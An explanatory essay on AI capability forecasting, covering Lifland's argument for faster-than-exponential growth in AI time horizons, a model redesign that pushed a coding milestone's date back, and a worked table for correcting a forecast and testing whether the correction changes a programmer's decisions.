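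In episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland gives about a 90% chance that AI's time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, up from 45% in the original model. He argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so its horizon must become infinite, which steady doubling can never achieve. To estimate how fast growth would speed up, he wrote down how much harder he thought some increases in horizon were than others, without knowing what date his answers would imply. He then gave a little weight to how well the curve fitted past data.

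The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and have the horizon become infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that this problem is unavoidable until people agree on a trend to extend. His argument that the horizon will become infinite gives little help in predicting when, because it fits 2045 as well as 2029. Lifland answered blind, which guards against choosing the inputs to get a preferred date but can't make the intuitions accurate.

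Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that disagreement about growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". Partly for this reason, they added the methods based on programmers' speed-up and company revenue. The agreement between the three methods would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each.

A second method can also reveal faults that testing the inputs would miss. With the inputs at their median values, the December redesign moved the model's date for a slightly stronger coding milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from new estimates of inputs, including slower growth in computing power and staff, and the other three came from changes to the model's design. In particular, the old version had assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, although improvements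 become harder to find. The group hadn't realized it was making this assumption, so the model had no input for it that a test could vary.

### Writing up the forecast

The December post gives most of what a reader needs to check a correction. Lifland gave the model's median for the coding milestone (late 2030), his own (mid-2032) and his reasons for the difference. He also moved his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved every date one year later, widened the forecast in both directions, and listed the evidence that would change his mind. Neither said how large a correction would have to be to change what someone should do.

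The form below adds that information. Its range comes from using stretch factors between 1 and 1.5. Given the uncertainty calculated above, there is about a three-in-four chance that the right factor is between 1 and 1.5.

| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Milestone and date of forecast | An AI that can replace all of a company's programmers; end of 2026 |
| Uncorrected forecast | 20% by the end of 2027, 50% by 2030, 80% by 2042; median at the end of 2030 |
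| First correction and reason | Add uncertainty with a log standard deviation of 0.3, because three wordings gave medians of 3, 5 and 5 years |
| Second correction and reason | Stretch the wait by 1.25, because twelve past forecasts about jobs came too early |
| Corrections considered but not made | The newsletter's incentives (direction unknown); Naam's figures (only one blind test) |
| Corrected forecast | 17% by the end of 2027, 45% by 2030, 76% by 2042; median at the end of 2031 |
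| Range | 14% to 20% by the end of 2027, 40% to 50% by 2030, 72% to 80% by 2042 |
| Correction that would change the decision | Evening course: a stretch above about 1.4. Accessible savings: a stretch above about 15 |

A reader who doesn't trust the record of the twelve jobs can remove the second correction, and the programmer should still take the course and keep the savings accessible. A reader who thinks the newsletter's forecasts lean much earlier than that record suggests would have to justify a factor above 1.4 to change the advice about the course.
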